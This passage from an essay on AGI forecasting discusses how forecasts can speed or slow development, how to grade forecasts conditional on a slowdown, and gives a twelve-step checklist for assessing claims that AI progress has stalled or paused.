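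Forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target the whole industry planned around. AGI forecasts might speed up development by attracting money and talent, or slow it down by alarming people. Some forecasters, including Lifland and colleagues, openly want the second effect. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also combined a forecast of very rapid progress with a call to pause until alignment and security are much better.

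A forecast that persuades developers to pause mostly changes the overall probability of AGI. If the forecast raises the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 60%, the overall probability falls from 41% to 32%, but the probabilities with and without a slowdown stay at 20% and 50%. A grader can score whichever of those two applies, regardless of what caused the slowdown. This addresses the concern that such forecasters cannot lose because they can say they were right if AGI arrives and that their warning worked if developers pause.

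This answer is incomplete. Warnings persuade more people when progress is visibly fast, so they remove fast cases from the group of cases without a slowdown, and the 50% will then look too high, as explained earlier. A forecast that attracts investment could also raise the 50% itself. Both effects are hard to measure. Forecasters can protect against them by including milestones that fall due within months, before the forecast has had time to change much, and by letting someone with no stake in the pause decide whether it met the definition.

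### A checklist for the next wall or pause

1. Write down the exact claim, who made it and when. Note whether it concerns one model, one company or the whole field.
2. Identify the stage: pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use or release. Work out when the public would notice.
3. If the claim is that progress has stalled, check whether the test has saturated and whether a new model is really overdue.
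4. Find out what else the company is trying.
5. Ask for results per unit of computing power. If large runs match what small ones predicted, the method is still working.
6. If the claim is a pause, look for the original training schedule, the start date and the condition for resuming.
7. Check who has confirmed the pause besides the company, and whether those people saw internal records.
8. Use the pause's length and the latest doubling time to estimate the most progress it could have cost. If only one stage stopped, expect much less.
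9. Watch rivals outside the pause, allowing about four months for them to catch up before drawing conclusions.
10. Compare the event with the definition of a slowdown you wrote earlier. If it falls short, the forecast without a slowdown still applies.
11. Ask how likely the announcement would be if the methods still worked, and how likely if they were exhausted. If the answers are close, leave your forecast almost unchanged.
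12. Record the new probabilities with the date, the reason and the next result that would change them.
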